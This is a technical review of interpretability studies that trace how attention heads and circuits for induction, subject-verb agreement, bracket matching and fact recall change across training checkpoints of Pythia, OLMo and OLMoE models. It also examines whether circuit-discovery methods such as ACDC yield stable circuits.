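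The threshold of 50 comes from Pythia-410M. When Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removed the 11 heads above it, the model's accuracy on these sequences fell to zero. The same threshold captured at least 94% of the effect in the three larger models. With a random position in place of B, 99% of scores in Pythia 1B stayed below about 2 at every checkpoint Xu tested, so the threshold was far above noise and did not need adjusting during training.

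Xu traced the induction heads in each finished model back through training. Two thirds of them had already passed the screen after 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 41 billion in OLMoE, which in each case is 2% of training or less. This suggests that the circuit forms early, but tracing backward can't show whether other early heads left, because it omits any head that was strong early and weak at the end. Xu therefore also screened all heads at each checkpoint, whether or not they were in the final circuit.

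### Which heads left and which joined

The first circuit consists of the heads above the threshold at the first checkpoint where any head passed it. Its Jaccard overlap with the final circuit was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100. The first-circuit sizes in the table follow from these overlaps and the departures that Xu reports.

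| Model | Heads in first circuit | Left | Joined later | Final circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3, including 5.7 | 7.0 | 4.4, 7.0, 7.1 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | None | 2, including 12.8 | 2.11, 4.12, 12.8 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 6.1, 7.15, 10.2 | 2, including 9.8 | 5.10, 7.0, 9.8, 12.14 | 0.29 |

So the same overlap of 0.33 describes two different histories. OLMo's circuit only gained heads, while Pythia's lost most of its original members.

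Some of the departing heads had been among the strongest. OLMoE's two most selective heads at the first checkpoint were 7.15, which fell from 165 to 3, and 6.1, which fell from 156 to 1. Pythia's 5.7 started at 164, close to the leading head, 4.4, at 172, and ended at about the threshold. Other heads grew stronger. Pythia's 7.0, which did not pass at first, reached 113, while OLMoE's 9.8 rose from 25 to 165 and OLMo's 12.8 rose from 1 to 56.

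The OLMo result is weaker than the others. Head 12.8 barely passes the screen and seems to add nothing to the task. Removing 2.11 and 4.12 lowers accuracy from 1% to 0.05%, and also removing 12.8 doesn't lower it further. Xu's statement that OLMo lost no heads also conflicts with other figures in the same paper. At least three heads passed the screen at 23 billion tokens, but the three final heads did not all pass until the end of training, so at least one of the early heads must have dropped out.

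In circuits this small, replacing one of three heads lowers the overlap to 0.5. OLMoE's earliest published checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, so its first observable circuit may already have changed since induction appeared.

### Removing the heads that left

Xu classified the departing heads by where they attended next and found two groups. Some became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Others became duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second A to the first A.

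To see whether induction still depended on these heads, Xu set their outputs to zero and measured the change in the percentage of sequences that the model completed correctly. For comparison, Xu removed equally many random heads from the same layers, repeating this with four to eight random draws. The result is a z-score,

$$z = \frac{\Delta - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change after removing the chosen heads, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes after removing random ones. A strongly negative z means that the chosen heads matter more than their neighbors.

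| Heads removed | Type at the end of training | Change at first circuit's checkpoint (points) | Change at end of training (points) | z at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the three that left | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia: final circuit | Induction | | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE: those that left, together | Two duplicate-token, one sink | −10.3 | −4.0 | Below 0 |
| OLMoE: 6.1 alone | Duplicate-token | | −3.1 | −5.5 |
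| OLMoE: 10.2 alone | Attention sink | | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE: those that joined later | Induction | −1.7 | −4.3 | Below 0 |
| OLMoE: 3.15 alone | Duplicate-token throughout | | −3.2 | −5.6 |

The heads that became sinks stopped contributing to performance. Pythia's three contributed 10.2 points early in training, but by the end the model did as well without them. This makes sense because a head that attends to the first token in every sequence can pass on very little about A or B.

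OLMoE's head 6.1 had a final induction selectivity of 1, no better than evenly spread attention, so by the screen's criterion it had left the circuit completely. Yet removing it eliminated 3.1 of the model's 4.8 points of accuracy. The screen measures where a head attends, and a head can lose the induction attention pattern but still supply something that induction needs. Since OLMoE contains both a sink that no longer matters and a duplicate-token head that does, Xu attributes the difference between the Pythia and OLMoE groups to what the heads became rather than to the models' architectures.

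Conversely, a head can have the attention pattern expected for a role without the model depending on it. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) examines indirect object identification, a task on which Pythia 1B predicts the right name 90.4% of the time. Removing the five heads with the clearest name-mover attention pattern raised that figure by 7 points, while removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 82 points.

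The ablation evidence has several weaknesses, and the worst is probably the models' low accuracy. The finished Pythia completes 4.05% of the sequences correctly, OLMoE 4.8% and OLMo just 1%. The 3.1-point drop for head 6.1 is about 62 sequences out of 2,000. Accuracy this low can also swing for unknown reasons. When Xu removed nine different random sets of heads from Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36%, and Xu could not explain why some removals helped so much. Repeating the controls only partly guards against this. With four controls, a z of −5.5 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

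The evidence for the duplicate-token outcome comes from one model and mostly from one head, because the study gives no separate result for head 7.15. Each of the three models is also a single training run. In six runs of a 51-million-parameter model, Xu found that different runs used different heads to retrieve a code word. The heads that leave will presumably also differ between runs, as Xu acknowledges.

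The models' test scores also cast doubt on Xu's conclusion that the ability to do induction stays stable while the heads change. At the early checkpoints, removing the departing heads lowered scores on the test Xu used to find them by about 10 points, so both models must have scored at least 10% then. By the end of training, they scored below 5%, a drop of more than half. Pythia's performance on indirect object identification, by contrast, stayed mostly steady while its heads exchanged roles. The finished models may still do induction well on ordinary text. In OLMoE, removing the final induction heads hurt predictions of repeated words in web text 7.5 times as much as removing random heads, but no one has made that comparison at the early checkpoints.

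### Why so many heads end up as sinks

Sinks accumulated throughout training. From the first checkpoint with sinks to the final one, the number of heads above a selectivity of 50 for the first token grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Xu found no head that stopped being a sink, at any threshold. Heads of more specialized types did lose their patterns. In OLMoE, for example, 22 heads stopped attending to their own position, while 29 others started.

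By the end of training, 58% to 81% of all heads count as sinks under a looser threshold of 30. A head that stops doing induction therefore has a good chance of becoming a sink because most heads do. But the spread of sinks doesn't necessarily displace induction heads. In OLMo, the share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after induction had appeared, and the model's two important induction heads are still in the final circuit.

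"Sink" also describes how a head behaves on random tokens. A head that does useful work on ordinary text might attend to the first token of a random sequence because the sequence contains nothing it can use. Earlier results in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) suggest one kind of work former induction heads could be doing.

Yin and Steinhardt studied few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task (such as countries with their capitals) and then a new case to complete. Function-vector heads are attention heads whose output encodes the task. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples were useless. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

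In seven Pythia models, examined at eight checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Many of the strongest function-vector heads began as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No function-vector head became an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be an early step toward the more powerful function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Or the heads may end up performing both functions, with a lower induction score because their attention is split between them. A difficulty for the second explanation, they say, is that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously reduces few-shot accuracy. That result shows that the function-vector mechanism can work without much induction,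 but not that the heads that changed had stopped performing induction. Testing that would require removing those heads and measuring induction, as Xu did. Neither study reports whether Pythia 1B's three sinks are function-vector heads.

If the first explanation is right, the algorithm for few-shot learning changes along with the heads. Few-shot accuracy begins to rise when induction heads appear, but in fully trained models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads with low function-vector scores lowers it about as little as removing random heads.

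### Whether duplicate detection belongs to induction

Xu says head 6.1 stayed important because it moved to a different step of the same circuit. It used to copy B, and now it finds the earlier A, which Xu describes as a step of induction, crediting Olsson and colleagues. The main evidence is head 3.15, which was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint. Its induction selectivity never rose above 1, and removing it at the end of training caused a 3.2-point drop.

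But the circuit that Olsson and colleagues describe has no such step, because the induction head looks directly for the record at B. Xu's experiments support the idea that the previous-token heads matter. Removing eight or nine of them reduced accuracy to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.3% in OLMoE, although removing that many heads, most of them in early layers, could also disrupt much else in the model.

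Duplicate-token heads could still contribute to induction by another route. A duplicate-token head at the second A could record the position of the first A, and a later head could then attend one place further on, to B. The order of layers in OLMoE allows this, since duplicate-token heads 3.15 and 6.1 come before induction heads 7.0, 9.8 and 12.14. GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit uses position in a similar way. More simply, the duplicate-token heads may only signal that a repetition is under way, which makes the model more likely to copy. Setting a head's output to zero cannot distinguish these explanations, because it removes everything the head sends to every later component.

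Whether OLMoE kept the same algorithm depends on which explanation is right. If it used both previous-token and duplicate-token information from the start, head 6.1 changed function within a stable algorithm, much as heads did in Pythia-160M. If it came to rely on duplicate-token heads only later, the algorithm itself changed, even though it still implements the same rule (after A B … A, predict B). Head 3.15 already had its duplicate-token pattern at the first checkpoint, which fits the first possibility, but Xu reports the effect of removing the head only for the end of training. Path patching from 3.15 to the queries of the induction heads, at both the first and last checkpoints, would directly test which explanation is right.

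The ratios that Tigges and colleagues computed for Pythia would not settle this kind of question either. Their repetition ratio counts both induction and duplicate-token heads, so it could stay the same even if a head switched from one type to the other, as head 6.1 did.

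## Agreement, brackets and facts: other tasks whose heads change

In name completion and induction, the model has to copy an answer that already appears in the prompt. Heads might change places only in copying tasks, since many heads can copy. Three studies have followed other kinds of tasks through training: subject-verb agreement, closing brackets and recalling facts. All three found that heads change, but some tested what the heads were doing more thoroughly than others.

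### Subject–verb agreement

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement in one training run of Pythia 1B and ten of Pythia-410M, each with a different random seed. A typical prompt is "The guard near the doctors", which should continue with "is", not "are". Each prompt has a twin that differs only in the number of the subject, such as "The guards near the doctors". Because the second noun can be singular or plural, a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would often fail. Yao and colleagues examined individual neurons, of which Pythia 1B has 8,192 in each MLP layer. Tigges and colleagues, who included agreement among their four tasks, had treated each MLP layer as a single unit.

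A model gets credit for a pair only if it prefers the right verb in both sentences. At step 512 the models still preferred singular verbs after every subject, so they failed almost every pair. By step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, Pythia 1B was right on 99.0% of pairs and the median 410M run on 96.9%. Accuracy then fell to 94.8% and 91.7% by the end of training. The 1B model's remaining errors were on sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject.

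To measure how much a component matters, Yao and colleagues start from the agreement gap, the average log ratio between the probabilities of the two verbs. For a single pair of verbs this is the same as the logit difference. Let $b$ be the original sentence, $s$ its twin, and $\ell_b$ and $\ell_s$ the verbs that agree with each. Then

$$G^b = \mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{p(\ell_b \mid b)}{p(\ell_s \mid b)}, \qquad G^s = \mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{p(\ell_b \mid s)}{p(\ell_s \mid s)}.$$

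A model that does the task well has a positive $G^b$ and a negative $G^s$. The necessity and sufficiency of a component, or set of components, $C$ are

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}.$$

Here $G^{C \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}$ is the gap on the original sentence when an average replaces $C$'s activations, and $G^{C \leftarrow s}$ is the gap when $C$'s activations on the twin replace them. In the finished 1B model, $G^b$ is 3.48 and $G^s$ is −3.48. Replacing head 13.7's activations with an average lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48, or 67%, necessary. Replacing them with its activations on the twin lowers the gap to −1.25, so the head is (3.48 + 1.25)/6.96, or 68%, sufficient.

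Here, "sufficient" means only that a component controls the answer when the rest of the model runs normally. The test changes just that component, whereas a faithfulness test corrupts everything outside the circuit. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the component could produce the answer without the others.

### How the heads and neurons changed

In Pythia 1B, two heads in the last layer carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb position early in training, and a head two layers earlier gradually replaced them. The table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency. The last column shows how many neurons at the subject together reach 50% on both measures.

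| Step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 | Subject neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 3.5% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

The old and new heads worked side by side for a long stretch, so the model always had at least one head carrying the number. From step 5,000 on, the three scores add up to between 77% and 87% at every checkpoint. Effects of separate interventions need not add up exactly, but the steady total suggests that head 13.7 took over the work that the other two stopped doing.

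The 410M runs were less uniform.

| 410M run | Leading head at step 2,000 | Leading head at the end | Subject neurons, step 2,000 | Subject neurons, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 22.11 (69.9%) | 22.11 (65.2%) | 766 | 12 |
| Seed 1 | 19.15 (89.9%) | 19.15 (80.7%) | 462 | 6 |
| Seed 2 | 23.10 (49.4%) | 21.9 (33.9%) | 345 | 48 |
| Seed 3 | 23.11 (55.6%) | 23.0 (52.5%) | 491 | 30 |
| Seed 4 | 17.8 (93.7%) | 22.6 (71.3%) | 446 | 255 |
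| Seed 5 | 20.15 (80.4%) | 20.15 (87.6%) | 477 | 29 |
| Seed 6 | 21.6 (42.1%) | 22.4 (56.2%) | 569 | 8 |
| Seed 7 | 17.3 (68.6%) | 17.3 (50.9%) | 473 | 14 |
| Seed 8 | 22.7 (85.0%) | 16.13 (48.6%) | 467 | 14 |
| Seed 9 | 23.1 (58.6%) | 16.14 (32.4%) | 472 | 58 |

The leading head changed in six runs and stayed the same in four. Yao and colleagues also report that no model, including the 1B model, had the same three top heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. A change in the top three can be minor, because the third head often does very little. In Pythia 1B, it scored 7.2% at step 2,000 and 6.4% at the end. The four runs that kept their leading head are better evidence of how common turnover is, and they show that a model can train for nearly 300 billion tokens without replacing its main agreement head.

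In the other runs, the work did not become concentrated in one head as it did in Pythia 1B, and the leading head's score fell in eight of the ten. But the number of subject neurons shrank in all the runs, in most of them from several hundred to a few dozen or fewer.

Yao and colleagues found those neurons with relevance patching, which scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the agreement gap with respect to that activation. They compute the gradient on a simplified copy of the model that treats nonlinear steps as locally linear, which makes the gradient less noisy. They then ranked the neurons by score and intervened on the top ones as a group. They tried group sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the counts are estimates, and a change from 21 to 41 may mean less than it seems to. With a stricter cutoff of 70%, the count for Pythia 1B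 rises again at the end of training.

The group's members changed much less than the heads did. All 21 neurons that Pythia 1B needed at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000. Twenty of them were still in the group at step 50,000, and 18 were in the final group. Even earlier in training, 70 of the 83 neurons at step 5,000 had been among the 555 at step 2,000. Two random groups of those sizes, drawn from the model's 131,072 MLP neurons, would usually share none.

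So the same neurons went on marking the subject's number while a different head came to carry it. To trace the connection, Yao and colleagues gave a neuron its activation from the twin sentence and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated this while holding fixed what a given head reads from the neuron's position. The part of the effect that disappears must have passed through that head:

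$$\mathrm{RSuff}_{n \to h} = \mathrm{Suff}(n) - \mathrm{Suff}(n;\ h\ \text{blocked}).$$

They did this for the 32 highest-ranked neurons at each of several positions. Early in training, the neurons' effects passed through head 15.7. Later the effects passed through both 15.7 and 13.7, and by the end mostly through 13.7.

The neurons may not have changed, although Yao and colleagues describe them as changing "allegiance". Head 13.7 could instead have learned to read a signal that had been in the residual stream since step 2,000. Dahiya and Blondin found something similar in Pythia-160M, where a late version of head 8.9, transplanted into the early model, could use information that the early model wrote. No one has tried this transplant with 13.7 or compared the subject neurons' outputs at different checkpoints.

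### The final circuit in Pythia 1B

Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit for the finished 1B model, consisting of head 13.7 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and eight are at the position where the model predicts the verb, in layers 14 and 15.

The ten subject neurons respond to plurals. One neuron in layer 5, for example, has an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and −0.1 on both singular nouns and non-nouns. The model apparently marks a plural subject with a signal and a singular one with no signal. At the verb position, three neurons favor the correct verb form and five work against it. Averaging out those five increases the agreement gap by about 25%, so they resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

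The whole circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Its one head scores 67% and 68% without the neurons, so most of the circuit's effect comes from that head. Yao and colleagues also intervened on the head together with every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, over 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit, but the scores rose only to 83% and 88%.

The information the head carries is also simple. Yao and colleagues searched its 256-dimensional value output for the subject's number using distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction in a model's activations controls an answer. Intervening on a single direction was 71% necessary and 71% sufficient, slightly more than for the whole head. Intervening on the other 255 dimensions changed the gap by less than 5%, toward better agreement.

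Yao and colleagues found the circuit on one kind of sentence, but it also works on others. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, and the scores were similar for subjects with a relative clause, such as "The guard that liked the doctor". When an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the verb position only work directly after a noun, and that other neurons perform the same function after an adverb. If so, part of the circuit depends on the sentence as well as on the stage of training.

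Yao and colleagues made several judgment calls in the construction. They added some neurons by hand to those found by relevance patching, and removed three that made little difference. They also left out the MLP in layer 0, because averaging it out at the subject damaged the model's predictions far more than averaging out a later layer. They think this MLP may be where the model first computes whether the noun is plural. They present the result as one route for the noun's number, and note that head 15.2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of this information.

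### What happened after loss spikes

Two of the 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had spikes in their training loss. The number of subject neurons jumped at about the same time as the spike, around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. These are also the only runs that replaced nearly all of their subject neurons. Seed 3 needed 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, with none in common. Seed 4 went from 35 to 255 and kept only one of the original 35.

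The spike did little harm to agreement in seed 3, and enough training remained for the number of neurons to fall again. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to do the task, relearned it, and still used a large group of neurons when training ended, which explains its high final count in the table. Yao and colleagues take the two runs as a sign that training tends to shrink the circuit once a model has learned agreement. Seeds 2 and 9 fit that less well, since their counts rose between step 50,000 and the end of training without any reported spike, from 23 to 48 and from 36 to 58.

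Replacement was more thorough in Seed 3 than in Pythia 1B, because Seed 3's neurons changed as well as its leading head, and the model still made verbs agree. It is unknown whether the new neurons represent grammatical number in the same way as the old ones did.

### Whether the agreement algorithm stayed the same

Yao and colleagues describe agreement in three steps: the model recognizes and stores the subject's number, carries it to the verb position, and favors the matching verb. They introduce these steps as the minimum that any circuit for the task must do, and later match them to the final circuit of Pythia 1B. They did not build a circuit for step 2,000 or for any of the 410M runs, and they did not look for the one-dimensional channel in head 15.7, so a constant algorithm is an assumption in this study.

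The assumption is also almost certain to hold. The two sentences in a pair differ only at the subject, and the model predicts the verb several tokens later, so any model that succeeds must carry the subject's grammatical number to the position where it predicts the verb. The scheme was useful for deciding what to look for, but it is too general to distinguish one algorithm from another. The account of name completion is more informative, because a model could in principle find the right name without detecting the repeated one.

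At a finer level of detail, the algorithm in Pythia 1B probably did change, in two ways. The first is that neurons came to process the heads' output. Heads 15.7 and 15.2 are in the last layer, and in Pythia a head's output can't reach the MLP in its own layer, so their output went straight into the prediction. Head 13.7 has two MLP layers after it, and in the final circuit eight neurons there help to turn the subject's number into a choice of verb. Relevance scores are consistent with this. At step 2,000 the highest score of any neuron at the verb position was about a fifth of the highest at the subject, but by the end of training it was 1.7 times as high.

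The second change is where the head reads the number from. At step 2,000, head 15.7 read it from the subject and not from the preposition. By the end of training, head 13.7 read it from both, though the route from the preposition was about half as strong. The preposition is the same word in both sentences of a pair, so an earlier head must have moved the number there from the subject, a relay that the model lacked at step 2,000.

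These results fit the claim that the algorithm persists while heads change, but only if "algorithm" means something as broad as storing, carrying and using the number. If the relay and the later processing count as steps of the algorithm, then Pythia 1B changed its algorithm, even though its accuracy stayed within about four points between the two checkpoints.

### Bracket matching

In a string such as "( [ ] )", each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. The standard algorithm keeps the open brackets in a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top, removes the top one whenever a bracket closes, and reads the top one to find which bracket must close next. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, chose this task because the algorithm gives an exact value for every intermediate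 quantity. They wanted to compare a circuit with the geometry of the model's loss, so they needed to establish the circuit separately. They studied Pythia 1B at all 154 checkpoints.

The score is the logit of the right closing bracket minus that of a randomly chosen wrong one. For each of three heads in layer 7, the table shows how much setting the head's output to zero lowers this score on strings with two types of bracket. A negative number means the model did better without the head.

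| Head | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| 7.5 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| 7.2 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Head 7.4 is the important one at first, then 7.5 and 7.2 gain importance, and only 7.2 still helps at the end. Head 7.4 goes from helping to harming, back to helping, and then to harming again, so the heads don't simply succeed one another. Five checkpoints are too few to tell whether such reversals are real stages or ordinary fluctuation between checkpoints.

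The number of components needed for the task also fell. Ji and colleagues removed all 144 heads and MLP layers, then restored them one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until the model recovered 80% of its normal score at that checkpoint. This took 24 components at step 1,000, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at the end. The trend resembles the shrinking groups of agreement neurons. But the target score differed between checkpoints, and a greedy search may not find the smallest set.

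Ablating heads one at a time can miss much of their combined effect, as it did for the eight heads in the first layer. At step 32,000, on strings with four types of bracket, zeroing all eight together lowered the score by 2.80, but the drops from zeroing each one alone added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the two figures were much closer, at 1.56 and 1.33. The intact model scored nearly the same at both checkpoints, 3.55 and 3.54. The heads apparently could compensate for one another at first, and later each one mattered separately.

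Part of this may come from replacing the heads' outputs with zeros. In another test of the finished model, zeroing the eight heads lowered the score by 1.78, but replacing their outputs with the average at each position lowered it by only 0.14. So most of what zeroing removed was a constant that later layers rely on, not information about which brackets were open. Ji and colleagues did not repeat the layer 7 comparison with averages at the earlier checkpoints, so those results may also come partly from using zeros.

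Ji and colleagues tested the algorithm, but only at the end of training. They found the directions in the residual stream that represent the contents of the stack and removed them from the outputs of eight early components. The share of closing brackets that the model predicted correctly fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of directions of the same size left it between 58% and 63%, so the finished model depends on something like a stack.

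The only evidence for the earlier checkpoints comes from probes, which are simple linear models fitted to predict a quantity from the activations. For the distance back to the bracket that must close next, the probes' $R^2$ rose from 0.03 at the start of training to 0.68 by the end, where 1 is perfect. Probes can't establish that the model uses a quantity. They could already predict nesting depth with an $R^2$ of 0.86 before any training, when the model couldn't use it. Ji and colleagues conclude that the represented quantities developed along with the components, so they don't present this as a fixed algorithm with changing heads.

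The model was also still learning to close brackets. With four types of bracket, the finished model put the right closing bracket first only 59.5% of the time. It had learned more than that figure suggests, because most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point, and among the four closing brackets it ranked the right one first 86% of the time. Even so, some of the changes in its heads may be part of learning the task, whereas the heads used for agreement changed after accuracy had leveled off.

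### Recalling facts

The largest model in these studies is OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tests it on 160 facts, using prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of", at about 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens of training and in the finished model at 2.7 trillion.

At this size, patching every head at every checkpoint was too expensive, so they used information flow routes. This method starts from the predicted token and works backward through the network, keeping each component whose contribution to the next stage is above a threshold. It needs no ablations. Hakimi and colleagues then sorted the heads by how widely they contributed:

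| Type of head | Where the head contributes | Chance of keeping the type until the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| General | Tokens throughout the sentences | 0.95 |
| Entity | Mainly the subject and the answer | 0.45 |
| Relation-answer | Answers to one kind of question, such as capitals | 0.72 |
| Answer-specific | The answer to a particular fact | 0.48 |
| Inactive | None of these | 0.96 |

Between the first checkpoint and the last, the number of active heads grew from 113 to 423. General heads increased from 94 to 233 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. Hakimi and colleagues describe answer-specific heads as having the highest turnover, although the very few entity heads were slightly less likely to keep their type. When an answer-specific head changed type, it usually became inactive or started to contribute to a whole class of questions.

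Hakimi and colleagues also report that the answer-specific heads at the last checkpoint before the finished model overlapped by only 0.2 with the final set. Almost 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate that checkpoint from the finished model, more than twice as much as all the earlier checkpoints cover together, which makes the low overlap less surprising.

The definitions of the head types probably also explain some of the turnover. A head counts as general based on its average contribution across every token of all 160 sentences, which smooths out small fluctuations. But it can count as answer-specific because of a single fact, and if the answer is one token long, a small fluctuation can push that one contribution across the threshold and change the label. Answer-specific heads would then seem to come and go more often than general heads even if both were equally stable. Hakimi and colleagues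 report the same overall trends with other reasonable thresholds, but changing the threshold would not remove the difference in averaging.

The MLP layers appeared steadier, and most stayed general throughout. Hakimi and colleagues caution that an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so it is likely to contribute to nearly everything. They also used a higher threshold for MLP layers (0.9) than for heads (0.1).

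The four types describe where a head contributes, not what it does. A head could move from answer-specific to relation-answer while doing the same thing for the original fact, just by becoming active for similar facts too. It could also keep its type but start to pass on different information. Hakimi and colleagues traced components but did not propose a sequence of steps for recalling a fact or test one by intervention. Their results are therefore evidence that heads change in a larger model, but not evidence for or against the algorithm staying the same.

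## Whether the change is in the model or in the discovery method

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing the circuits a discovery method finds at different checkpoints. But a method can find two different circuits in the same weights, so some of the reported change in attention heads may come from the method rather than from training.

### How one model can yield two circuits

Many automated methods prune greedily. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a standard method, starts with every edge in the model and tests the edges one at a time, working back from the output. To test an edge, it replaces the value the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

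Suppose edges a and b carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. While b is in place, removing a changes the output by 0.0009. With a threshold of 0.0010, ACDC removes a and then has to keep b. On another sample of prompts, removing a might change the output by 0.0011, and ACDC would then keep a and could remove b. The two circuits work equally well but share neither edge. A small change in the weights between checkpoints could also change which edge ACDC keeps, even if the model went on using both edges as before.

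EAP-IG has a related problem. It scores all edges at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Many edges may score close to the cutoff, so small shifts in their scores can move some into the circuit and others out.

The choice of corrupted input also affects which heads are found. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the heads of GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, corrupting the prompt either by adding random noise to its encoding or by swapping a token for a similar one. The two methods identified mostly different heads. Token swapping identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, which earlier work had also found, but noise identified only 7.10 and 9.1 of these four.

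### Seventy-five circuits from five finished models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much circuits can differ when the weights stay fixed. They used five finished Pythia models, so none of the differences they found can come from training.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a token-copying task and varied how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the correct continuation was the target. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for length, and added a control condition that sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on each of the five models, with newly sampled words every time, which gave 75 circuits.

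The models above 70 million parameters got at least 92.9% of prompts right in every band, and their circuits kept at least 80% of that accuracy. Removing a circuit from its model left at most one correct answer in 225. By the usual standards, all these circuits were good. Pythia-70M got only 30% to 67% of prompts right, so its results are less informative.

The first two columns of numbers below show the average Jaccard overlap between the edges of two circuits. The core consists of the edges that all five conditions share.

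| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy of full circuit | Accuracy of core, edge-level | Accuracy of core, source-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 30% | 51% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 62% | 95% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 51% | 99% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 42% | 99% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 12% | 97% |

Two circuits from the same model, task and frequency band could therefore have an overlap below 0.4. Some of this variation occurs even when the prompts stay the same. When Bayat Makou and colleagues reran ACDC on identical data for a second task, subject-verb agreement, the set of edges it found changed for every model. One circuit in Pythia-160M went from 88 edges to 99.

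Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band. The difference was small, between 0.013 and 0.032, but statistically reliable in all five models. A researcher who looked only at structure could conclude that the models process rare and common words with different circuits.

### Whether the different circuits do different things

The circuits were largely interchangeable. On new prompts from the same band, a circuit scored between 99% and 102% of its original accuracy. To compare bands, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the core, added the edges specific to one band and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

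The paper defines band-specific edges as those that appear in only one of the five conditions. However, in every model the reported gain on the original band equals the full circuit's advantage over the core, so the test probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, not just the band-specific ones. If so, the test still shows that whole circuits transfer between bands, but it shows little about band-specific edges.

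Other results suggest that those edges are mostly noise. Only about 1% of them recur in all three extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of core edges. A larger core, made of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in the models above 70 million parameters.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared the edges ACDC selected with the rankings from a second method, EAP-IG. They ranked all edges by EAP-IG score and set a cutoff that would give a circuit of the same size. Between 59% and 84% of the band-specific edges fell below the cutoff, compared with 20% to 32% of core edges. Most of the edges that came and went were therefore also marginal in the EAP-IG ranking.

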